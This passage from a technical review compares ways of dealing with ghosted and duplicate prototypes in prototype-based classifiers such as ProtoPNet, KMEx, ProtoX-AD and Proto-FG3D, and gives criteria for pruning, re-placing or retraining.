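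In the six-prototype example, the squared distances are 23.0 for A3, 84.5 for B3, and at most 1.0 for the rest. The two remote prototypes therefore get by far the strongest pull. ProtoPNet's clustering term lacks this pull. But two prototypes with the same nearest example are both pulled towards it, and they become duplicates if they reach it. A coverage loss is therefore a good remedy for out-of-distribution prototypes but a doubtful one for near-duplicates. *ProtoX-AD* reports no ghosting rate, so it is unclear how well the loss works in practice.

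*ProtoX-AD* compares its trained prototypes with KMEx on time series. Its explanations were closer to the test examples than KMEx's on every dataset. However, its decoder draws smooth, average-looking curves, while KMEx shows a real training example, noise included. An average is usually closer to a new example than another single example is, so the result doesn't show that *ProtoX-AD*'s prototypes are better placed. Neither model was consistently better at finding anomalies.

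*Proto-FG3D* (Ma, Cong and colleagues, 2025) deals with crowding more directly. Its model classifies three-dimensional shapes from 12 views of each, and during training it divides each class's views equally among that class's 20 prototypes. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its share, so none goes without examples. The training data has 2,027 sedans but only 14 tricycles, so each sedan prototype gets about 1,200 views and each tricycle prototype about eight.

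A prototype that gets an equal share of the views in training may still go unused at prediction time. The model then uses the nearest prototype, and a view can count towards one prototype's share while being closer to another. Equal shares also work badly for uneven classes. If 1% of a class looks unusual, a prototype that must take 5% of the views has to mix the unusual ones with ordinary ones.

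### Choosing between pruning, re-placing and retraining

Pruning is enough when the remaining prototypes already cover the data, which can be checked from the distances between training images and their activated prototypes. If those distances are small and only a few prototypes are ghosted, deleting the ghosts is the smallest change and keeps the model people have already tested. With a linear layer, either near-duplicate prototypes need merging or the final layer needs retraining after the deletion.

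Re-placing is the better choice when most of a class's prototypes are ghosted or many of its images are far from all of them. For whole images, KMEx is the obvious method to try first, because it is fast and doesn't change the encoder. It produces a new classifier that needs its own tests, because its predictions on individual images can differ from the old classifier's even when overall accuracy is the same. For a ProtoPNet whose prototypes drifted after the last projection, projecting again is a smaller change. It keeps the linear layer, but that layer needs retraining after removing duplicate prototypes. It also can't fix poorly spread prototypes, since it only moves each one to the nearest example.

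KMEx can also show when retraining is necessary. If it is far less accurate than the original network, even with more prototypes per class, the classes probably overlap too much in the embedding space for a nearest-prototype classifier to separate them well. A different encoder is then more likely to help than another set of centres. Retraining also makes sense when users need something KMEx doesn't provide, such as pictures from a decoder or accurate explanations based on parts of the image.

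None of the training losses above guarantees a ghosting rate of zero, so ghosted prototypes need to be counted again after retraining. If any remain, pruning and k-means can still be used, and the new encoder may be a better starting point for both.
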